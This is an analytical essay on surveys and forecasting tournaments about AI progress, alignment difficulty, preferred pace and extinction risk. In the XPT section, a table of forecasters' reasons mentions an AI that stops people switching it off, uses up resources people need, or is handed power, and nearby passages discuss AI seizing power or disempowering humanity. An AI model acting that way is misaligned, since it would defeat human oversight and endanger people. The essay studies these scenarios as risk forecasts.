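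Experts' forecasts in LEAP differed little by profession. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. This seems to conflict with the divide between companies and universities in the interviews, but the comparisons came from LEAP's early questions, which were mostly about benchmarks, investment and the use of AI rather than explosive growth. Individual experts still differed a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report on the project, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

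### What the 23% measured

LEAP's most contested result concerns three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this figure as the chance that the world would most closely match the scenario.

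The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why these are different quantities. Imagine a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share that this person expects is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

Another forecaster might be certain that progress won't be rapid but expect 26% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 26%, although the first forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP used squared errors, so the first forecaster's best answer is the average of the shares they expect, weighted by likelihood, which is 26%. With absolute errors, it would have been 10%, the share they expect in the more likely outcome.

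The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the question, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", but the institute can check a forecast of how the panel will vote in 2030. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, added that the report's main findings rest on several other pieces of evidence.

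These are good reasons to ask about the panel's vote, but not to leave out the simpler question. The correction also can't show what people meant, since the full question was more than three pages long and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. As titotal suggests, the institute could ask for the probability of each scenario directly and add a separate question that it can score. Until it does, the 23% is poor evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

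Other LEAP questions show the disagreement more clearly. In 2025, the panel forecast whether, by 2040, AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts gave it at least 81% and another quarter 30% or less.

### How the forecasts have held up

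In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey had given AI even odds of solving a problem of this kind by about 2050.

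ESPAI's question required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end, according to an account thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), so on a strict reading the proof doesn't meet that condition. But it makes the 2050 forecast look far too late. Researchers had also expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve such a problem, and no AI could write one in 2006, two decades before the proof.

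Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that within ten years AI could match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. Field and colleagues note that an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, two years after the survey. The Olympiad is for school students, so this is indirect evidence about the Putnam, but it suggests that the forecast was not too optimistic.

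Forecasts from the 2016 survey have a more balanced record. Levermore (2023) compared the survey's dates for narrow tasks with events up to March 2023 and counted ten milestones reached, where researchers had expected nine. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their probabilities, was 0.21, modestly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would normally give. The score would have been worse if their dates had all been 1.5 times as far away, or sooner by the same factor.

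Researchers surveyed after 2016 predicted later dates than the 2016 respondents did for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare, and for the automation of truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons. These revisions suggest that progress on many tasks had been slower than those respondents expected, though they don't prove that any particular forecast failed.

More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.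 Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The junior professionals who expected HLMI so soon did better. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. This somewhat supports their view of the near future, but predicting next year's benchmark scores is much easier than predicting when AI will surpass people at everything.

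## Do researchers agree on how hard alignment is and what should follow?

Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2023, most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed considered it an important problem, and most considered it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems. If researchers agreed that alignment was hard enough to need an early start, their disagreement about dates would matter less.

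### Getting what you ask for

AI Impacts introduced the subject by summarizing Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system can give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted, because its objective leaves something out. King Midas had this problem when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

Suppose an AI system divides 100 hours of hospital staff time between treating patients and cleaning wards. If its score depends only on how many hours go to treatment, the highest-scoring plan leaves none for cleaning. Adding cleanliness to the score would fix this case, but the developers would also have to think of everything else people care about in a hospital.

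Respondents then answered three questions, which Grace and colleagues report as follows.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does this argument point at an important problem? | 41% say very important, 13% among the most important in the field |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | 36% say harder, 21% much harder |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | Generally not rated more valuable |

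Modest majorities considered the alignment problem very important (54%) and harder than other problems in AI (57%), but they may not be the same people. If everyone answered both questions, the share who held both views could be anywhere from 11% (54 + 57 − 100) to 54%. Since 43% did not think alignment was harder than other problems, researchers don't agree on its difficulty either.

Much of the apparent conflict with the third answer comes from the questions' different scales. Researchers could call dozens of problems "very important", but they had to rate the value of working on alignment against the rest of the field. Only 13% put alignment among the field's most important problems, so it isn't surprising that few thought it deserved work ahead of the others. Some researchers still consider the problem both important and hard but see no special value in working on it now.

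### Reasons to leave it for later

Some of these researchers may expect advanced AI to be a long way off. A researcher who doesn't expect machines to outperform people at every task until 2100 might think today's alignment methods will be useless by then. AI Impacts could use its raw data to check whether people who gave later dates also saw less value in working on alignment now.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose only slightly. This is only weak evidence that distant dates weren't the main reason other researchers didn't want a higher priority. If they had been, the share would probably have risen more. However, the question was about priority relative to the current level, and researchers may have thought society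 was already doing more by 2023.

Others may doubt that extra work would achieve much. The expected benefit of a year's work is roughly the value of solving the problem multiplied by the chance that the year's work makes the difference. Suppose solving alignment is worth 100 units and one researcher's year has a 0.1% chance of making the difference, while a better tumour detector is worth 1 unit and the same year has a 20% chance. The expected benefits are 0.1 and 0.2 units, so the researcher should choose the tumour detector, even though solving alignment is worth a hundred times as much.

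The answers about difficulty are only an indirect test of this explanation. If people who called alignment much harder than other problems also saw less value in working on it today, that would fit. But a hard problem that few people have studied may still have easy first steps, and some researchers may see difficulty as a reason to start early. AI Impacts didn't ask how much progress an additional researcher would make.

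A third possibility is that many respondents had ordinary failures in mind when they called the problem important. Russell's argument applies to a video site whose algorithm maximises viewing time and so promotes outrage, as well as to a machine that takes over the world. Someone thinking of the video site could call the problem very important without seeing any threat to humanity.

This is the easiest explanation to test, because nearly every respondent also gave a probability for extremely bad outcomes. If those who called alignment very important gave no higher probabilities than everyone else, they were probably thinking of something milder. AI Impacts also asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", while only 16% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". This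 makes the explanation plausible, because researchers who hold the majority view could still take Russell's problem seriously as an engineering fault. But the question didn't specify whose concerns, so some respondents may have been thinking of films about killer robots.

All three explanations could be true of different people. The next survey could ask anyone who calls the problem important, but not especially valuable to work on now, to choose a reason.

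### What counts as safety research

Researchers agreed more about safety research in general. Of the 1,329 who answered, 70% wanted society to prioritise it more than it does now. Grace and colleagues found that this share had grown since the earlier surveys but had barely grown since 2022, even though ChatGPT launched between the last two rounds.

The 70% is compatible with the lukewarm answers about the value of alignment work, because a researcher can want more safety research without wanting a lot of it. For example, a researcher might want safety's share of AI research to double from 2% to 4% and still think that most other problems in AI are at least as valuable to work on.

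It also says little about which dangers researchers want to reduce. AI Impacts defined safety research as any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than at improving their capabilities. The examples included:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety;
- studying long-term existential risks;
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification;
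- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI.

In the invented example, Expert A fears misaligned AI and Expert B fears misuse, but both could ask for more research of this kind. So could someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero but worries about deepfakes.

Some respondents saw a version of the definition with an extra example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers differed from the others' by only 0.03 standard deviations on average. If the two groups were about the same size, the survey can rule out a difference of more than about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction. Researchers may already have read the definition as covering bias, or one more example may have made little impression. The small difference doesn't show that they want the same research. Asking them to divide a fixed budget between, say, loss of control, misuse and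 bias would reveal much more about their priorities.

A more recent paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, summarises points on which AI researchers around the world agree, but warns that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to improve governance or transparency, or to get anyone to adopt best practices. Researchers who agree that the tools are worth developing can still disagree about whether governments should require companies to use them.

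### Faster or slower?

AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster progress. Four-fifths chose one of the three middle options, but three times as many people wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress.

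The question included an instruction to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that careful developers would fall behind reckless ones. Respondents who followed the instruction were therefore disagreeing about speed itself, not about whether rivals would keep to an agreement.

The answers also show that researchers' support for safety research is a poor guide to their views on pace. Since 70% wanted more safety research and about 35% wanted slower progress, at least half of those who wanted more safety research must have been content with the current speed or wanted to go faster. They may hope that safety research will make rapid progress safe, or want protection against harms that have little to do with speed.

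Estimates of extinction risk are also a poor guide to preferences about pace. In the same survey, 47% of those who saw the general question gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts assigned these questions at random, so at least roughly 12% of researchers must see a risk that large and still not want progress to slow down. Those two views can be consistent. Someone who thinks the risk would be 10% at any speed has no reason to wait longer for new medicines. Someone else might put extinction at 0.1% and want slower progress so that schools and workers have time to adapt.

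The UCL survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues ran in the summer of 2024, also found researchers divided. According to Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead. These figures don't show that support for slowing down had grown since ESPAI's 2023 round, because a researcher who wanted somewhat faster progress could easily reject developing AI "as quickly as possible".

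In the UCL survey, opposition to developing AI as quickly as possible mostly didn't come from a belief that AI does more harm than good. Only 9% of respondents said that its risks outnumber its benefits, while 54% said the reverse and 33% considered them roughly equal. If the same people answered both questions, at most a quarter of those who opposed the fastest possible development thought that the risks outnumber the benefits.

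### Calls for restraint in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. They asked for the ability to slow down, so a person could sign without wanting to slow down yet.

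The statement warns that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems, but signatories who added comments emphasised different dangers. Dawn Song pointed to AI agents that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which could enable large-scale cyberattacks. Stephanie Chan worried that AI might advance much faster than societies and states can adapt. Laura Weidinger objected to a race with no assurance that the technology will serve the public interest. They could all support the same request while having different catastrophes, or none, in mind.

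ESPAI gives a rough idea of where such tools might have the most effect. AI Impacts asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if each of five inputs, considered separately, had been halved. On average, they thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. This suggests that limits on chips would slow AI more than limits on research staff. But the estimates varied widely, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question.

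In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. It also reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". These statements are significant because they come from people who know the technology well. But people who sign statements or resign in public select themselves, so their views aren't evidence of what share of researchers want a slowdown.

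In a survey reported in November, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Comparing this result with the 34.7% from ESPAI in 2023 doesn't show that opinion has changed, because the two figures measure different things. The new figure includes people who want to stop as well as people who want to slow down, and it concerns only frontier development. ESPAI's question covered AI progress worldwide and had no option to stop. A researcher could, for example, want to halt the largest training runs while hoping for faster progress in medical AI.

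Answers to the same question could change even if nobody changed their mind about the best speed, because "slower" means slower than the current speed. In 2023, most respondents thought progress in their own area of AI had sped up since they started working in it, and Song wrote in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the pace was still accelerating. If 57% of those who were content with the speed in 2023 found the speed in 2026 too fast, that alone would raise the share who want slower progress from 34.7% to 50%.

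The November result is therefore a reason to ask again, but it doesn't measure how far opinion has moved. AI Impacts is well placed to do this because it keeps almost all of its questions identical from one survey to the next. A new round could repeat the 2023 question about pace, add one about stopping frontier development, and then ask respondents which danger they hope to avoid.

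## Where did experts and superforecasters part ways in the persuasion tournament?

At the end of the XPT, the median AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. ESPAI respondents spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey, whereas XPT participants had four months to debate and explain their forecasts. Those explanations make it easier to see where the specialists and superforecasters disagreed, although the questions covered fewer kinds of disaster than the word "existential" suggests.

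### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute has published conflicting breakdowns of the 169 participants. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the study's lead author said the institute wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert in which field. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. A reader commenting on Hadshar's post notes that 42% of the experts had attended an effective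 altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' medians are therefore not a reliable measure of what AI researchers in general think.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts.
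3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament had 59 questions. Everyone answered those about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks, clean energy and nuclear weapons.

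For the shorter-range questions, the institute set money aside to reward accurate forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect the best score by reporting what they believe. Under squared error, which is one such rule, someone who thinks an event is 20% likely expects a penalty of 0.16 for answering 20% and 0.17 for answering 10%. Participants could also win cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

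The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used a substitute called reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned money for the accuracy of those predictions. Hadshar lists incentives as an advantage of the XPT over ordinary surveys, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the published long-range figures are mainly participants' own forecasts, for which they were not paid.

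There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people more careful. In another experiment that Karger described, 1,500 members of the public forecast events whose outcomes would soon be known. A third had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. That supports the method for short-range questions, but nobody can yet check whether it works for forecasts about 2100.

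### The forecasts for 2100

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Participants estimated the probability of each by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
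| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |

The first two rows include experts from every field, but the AI rows include only the 29 or 30 AI specialists, and the nuclear row includes only about ten nuclear specialists. The 3% and 6% estimates therefore come from different groups, so comparing them doesn't show that experts attribute half of all extinction risk to AI.

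Experts and superforecasters disagreed about dangers that have no long geological record. They gave nearly the same probability for extinction by asteroids and similar events, which do have one, so the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything.

The tournament didn't ask about catastrophes from pathogens because the institute's funders worried that discussing engineered diseases could give people dangerous ideas. Most participants answered questions about these catastrophes in a separate survey afterwards. This table shows the superforecasters' medians for 2100 from Hadshar's post, with the ratio of the two figures in the last column.

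| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. They apparently saw AI as the only man-made danger that could easily cause human extinction.

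The AI specialists' medians imply that about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, similar to the superforecasters' 18%. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match what any one person believed. But they suggest that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about how bad it would be.

The groups also disagreed about when AI might cause extinction. AI specialists gave a 1.1% chance of it happening by 2050, more than a third of their estimate for 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.03%, or 8% of their estimate for 2100. The specialists' estimate was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so a comparison limited to 2100 hides a large disagreement over timing. The shrinking ratio doesn't mean that the groups would have agreed about a later century, because the gap in percentage points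 grew over the same period.

### Which routes to catastrophe the questions covered

The XPT divided risk by cause, severity and date, but had no separate questions about disempowerment, misuse or authoritarian control. For AI extinction, forecasters gave only the probability that AI would cause it, so one estimate could include both a rogue system and a terrorist using a chatbot.

The teams did count both. One team's explanation mentioned a "super pathogen" that an AI might release accidentally or on purpose. Another included the use of ordinary, narrow AI in already dangerous areas such as war, nuclear material and pathogens. A third team worried that armed forces would adopt AI they didn't understand and start a nuclear war with it.

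So participants put at least some deaths from an AI-designed pathogen under AI. During the tournament, the only other place to count them was the total for all causes, because the questions about pathogens came later. In the later survey, someone could have counted the same disaster again under engineered pathogens. As a result, nobody can split the 3% and the 0.38% into misalignment and misuse, or tell whether AI specialists and superforecasters would have split them the same way. Experts A and B, who gave the same total for opposite reasons, would have looked identical in the XPT.

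A definition based on deaths also leaves out some of the outcomes people fear most. If an AI system seized power, killed 5% of humanity and ruled everyone else forever, that would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the XPT's definitions, though ESPAI's respondents could have counted it as permanent and severe disempowerment.

The same belief can therefore raise one headline estimate and lower the other. A team in the XPT argued that AIs with any interest in people would probably want to rule them rather than wipe them out, since people could be useful. Hadshar lists this among the arguments for a lower forecast, which it is when the question is about extinction. In ESPAI, it would be a reason for a higher answer. ESPAI's median of 5% and the XPT specialists' 3% measure different things, even though the figures look similar.

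Readers of Hadshar's post raised this problem soon after its publication. One asked for future tournaments to include authoritarian takeover, a lasting dystopia and permanent loss of control. Another asked why a tournament about existential risk had left such outcomes out, and the reply was that extinction and catastrophe were probably easier to define precisely. That is a fair practical reason, since it is much easier to agree on how many people survived than on who is in control. The second reader also guessed that estimates for existential risk would fall somewhere between those for catastrophe and extinction. But they could easily be higher than both if people think AI is more likely to take control than to kill on a huge scale.

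### Similar forecasts of progress, different forecasts of harm

Experts and superforecasters were much closer on what AI would be able to do. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger called the two groups' agreement on several of these questions remarkable.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI exists, as defined by a long list of abilities | 2046 | 2060 |
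| AI has written three New York Times bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| Cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 | $65 million | $35 million |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |

In the first three rows, experts expected moderately faster progress than superforecasters did. In the last row, the two groups differed by a factor of about ten, close to their difference on extinction. Growth of 15% would be more than twice the world economy's fastest rate on record, so this question is about AI's effect on the world rather than its abilities. Superforecasters apparently thought very capable AI could arrive and still change the economy gradually, because companies and governments would take time to use it. Someone who expects slow change will also expect people to have more time to deal with AI's dangers.

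The institute also compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The two groups' median forecasts on short-range questions hardly differed. This is evidence against the idea that worried people are just those who expect faster progress over the next few years.

However, agreement about dates depends on the definition, as it did in ESPAI. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, though they had given advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. The AGI question required AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform society as profoundly, which superforecasters evidently saw as a far higher standard than the long list of abilities used to define advanced AI.

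The same survey asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than the tournament's because they cover only people who answered the survey.) At face value, doubts about AGI explain some of the superforecasters' low estimates, but far from all of the gap, which remained sixfold.

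Some respondents may have answered a broader question than the institute intended, because the wording that Hadshar quotes asks about "the probability of human extinction" without saying that AI has to cause it. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the medians for the question that assumes AGI. The match may be a coincidence, especially as the 6% for all causes came from experts in every field. But if some respondents did answer the broader question, the survey exaggerates how much AGI would worry them. Asking everyone about extinction caused by AI, with and without assuming AGI, would remove the doubt.

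### The reasons participants gave

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The main ones concerned five questions.

| Question | Reasons for a lower estimate | Reasons for a higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will powerful AI exist in time? | Current methods may need new breakthroughs, and past predictions came too early | Progress has beaten forecasts, and more computing power may keep improving AI |
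| Could it kill so many people? | Millions live in remote places, and armies would fight back | It could use pathogens, nuclear weapons, supply chains or unknown technologies |
| Would it have a reason to? | It would bear no ill will, and space has more resources than Earth | It might stop people switching it off, or use up what they need to live |
| Will its goals be the right ones? | Safety research is growing, and AI could help with it | Safety research lags behind, and there may be few chances to fix mistakes |
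| Will people give it power? | Laws will limit it, and humans will keep control of weapons | Handing over decisions is efficient, and regulation may fail |

Much of the argument against extinction was about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes, and argued that an AI trying to protect itself would have little reason to hunt them down. Others argued that people could die as a side effect of what an AI did. One team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill even remote tribes.

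The argument about remote populations can't explain most of the disagreement. It is a good argument against extinction, but it barely applies to a catastrophe, which requires only one person in ten to die. The specialists' estimate for an AI catastrophe was still nearly six times the superforecasters', so the more important differences must be in the other rows. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the less worried participants expected AI progress to slow down, were more optimistic about alignment, and were more confident that people would not use dangerous systems. He added that the institute's staff had to condense millions of words to find these patterns, so other readers might have chosen different ones.

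These reasons roughly match steps in the argument about loss of control, and two superforecasters with the same low estimate could have doubted different steps. One might think advanced AI will come too late to matter before 2100, while another might expect it by 2050 but trust governments to restrain it. Evidence of faster progress would worry only the first.

General attitudes may also have influenced the forecasts. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for others, even seemingly unrelated ones. Karger suggests that this may be because people differ in how fragile they think the world is. He also suggests that someone who expects AI to make both pandemics and nuclear war more likely will give all three a high probability. If the first explanation is the main one, each person's estimate for AI partly reflects how fragile they think the world is,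 rather than their views on AI specifically.

### Why the discussion changed so little

When participants first forecast alone, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start.

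The fall in the experts' median is hard to attribute to mutual persuasion, because the superforecasters moved further from the experts' original position, so any persuasion went in one direction. Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out, and if the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left would not have moved much anyway. He notes that the change is statistically significant only if each forecast is treated as independent, which is doubtful because the forecasters had spent months discussing the question in teams.

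The quality of the discussion varied widely. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert relied on a philosopher's published estimate, a superforecaster replied that this was only one man's opinion, and neither made progress after that. In comments on Hadshar's post, one participant remembered a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 humans would be born in the future. Others gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

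The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted in the same comments, thought the discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks because there were too many questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong. His main success was with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect, but who came to see the problem as solvable after McCluskey pointed them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. That person probably had other doubts that the two never got to discuss. McCluskey's account fits Karger's view that the tournament should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

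Karger and colleagues argue that the results would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically, but make more sense if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions that won't be settled in their lifetime. In support, they report that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

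The first finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who sincerely believes that the danger begins when AI surpasses people, and that this is decades away, would make those forecasts. The second is stronger evidence, because people who listen carefully to their opponents should know roughly what those opponents think. Even so, misjudging other people's opinions doesn't show that someone is wrong about AI.

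Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about how to divide resources among the risks. The institute asked how they would allocate an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers, and both groups gave AI the largest share each time. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament. These choices are consistent with their forecasts, since both groups rated AI the most likely cause of extinction, even though their estimates of that probability differed eightfold.

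### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 questions. (It counts 172 in total, presumably because many of the original 59 asked about several dates.) The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

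Overall equality hides a clear difference on AI. This table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
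| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four results, superforecasters by more. Experts had given each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. The results are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they really amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were four independent tests would give about 65 to 1.

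Superforecasters were also further off than experts on the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. Karger said during 2024 that both forecasts would probably prove too low. One of Hadshar's readers cites an estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, had already cost around $60 million to train.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but only the AI specialists were more accurate. The two groups were different people with different expertise, but the pattern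 is a reason not to assume that specialists are better at predicting the future of their own technology, since they may just tend to expect more from it.

Individual forecasters generally failed to beat simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. This gives some support to using group medians, though they didn't beat the trend rule either.

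### What this implies for 2100

The results on AI are a reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction. Participants who were very worried about AI and those who weren't had made similar short-range forecasts, so unexpected benchmark results could do little to show which group was right. This is consistent with the lack of correlation, mentioned earlier, between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-range risk. Most of those questions weren't about AI. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be a more relevant test, but there are still too few of them to judge individuals with much confidence.

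Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, also favour lower estimates. Among the fifth of participants with the best scores, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for the five AI specialists and 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters. These low figures deserve extra weight if people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the world. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may know. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. A worried specialist who assumed that others felt the same would also score badly, whether or not the worry was justified. Moreover, five specialists are too few to settle the matter.

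The selection of participants could bias the results in both directions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they didn't think the risks were real. The most alarmed experts may have stayed away because they preferred to work on the problem. The institute also gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk. One of Hadshar's readers points out that four of the seven were exactly 5%, and suspects that the list drew the experts towards similar numbers. Superforecasters presumably saw the same list and still gave much lower estimates, so it can't have had a strong effect on everyone. But the list does make the similarity between the XPT specialists' estimates and earlier surveys weaker independent confirmation.

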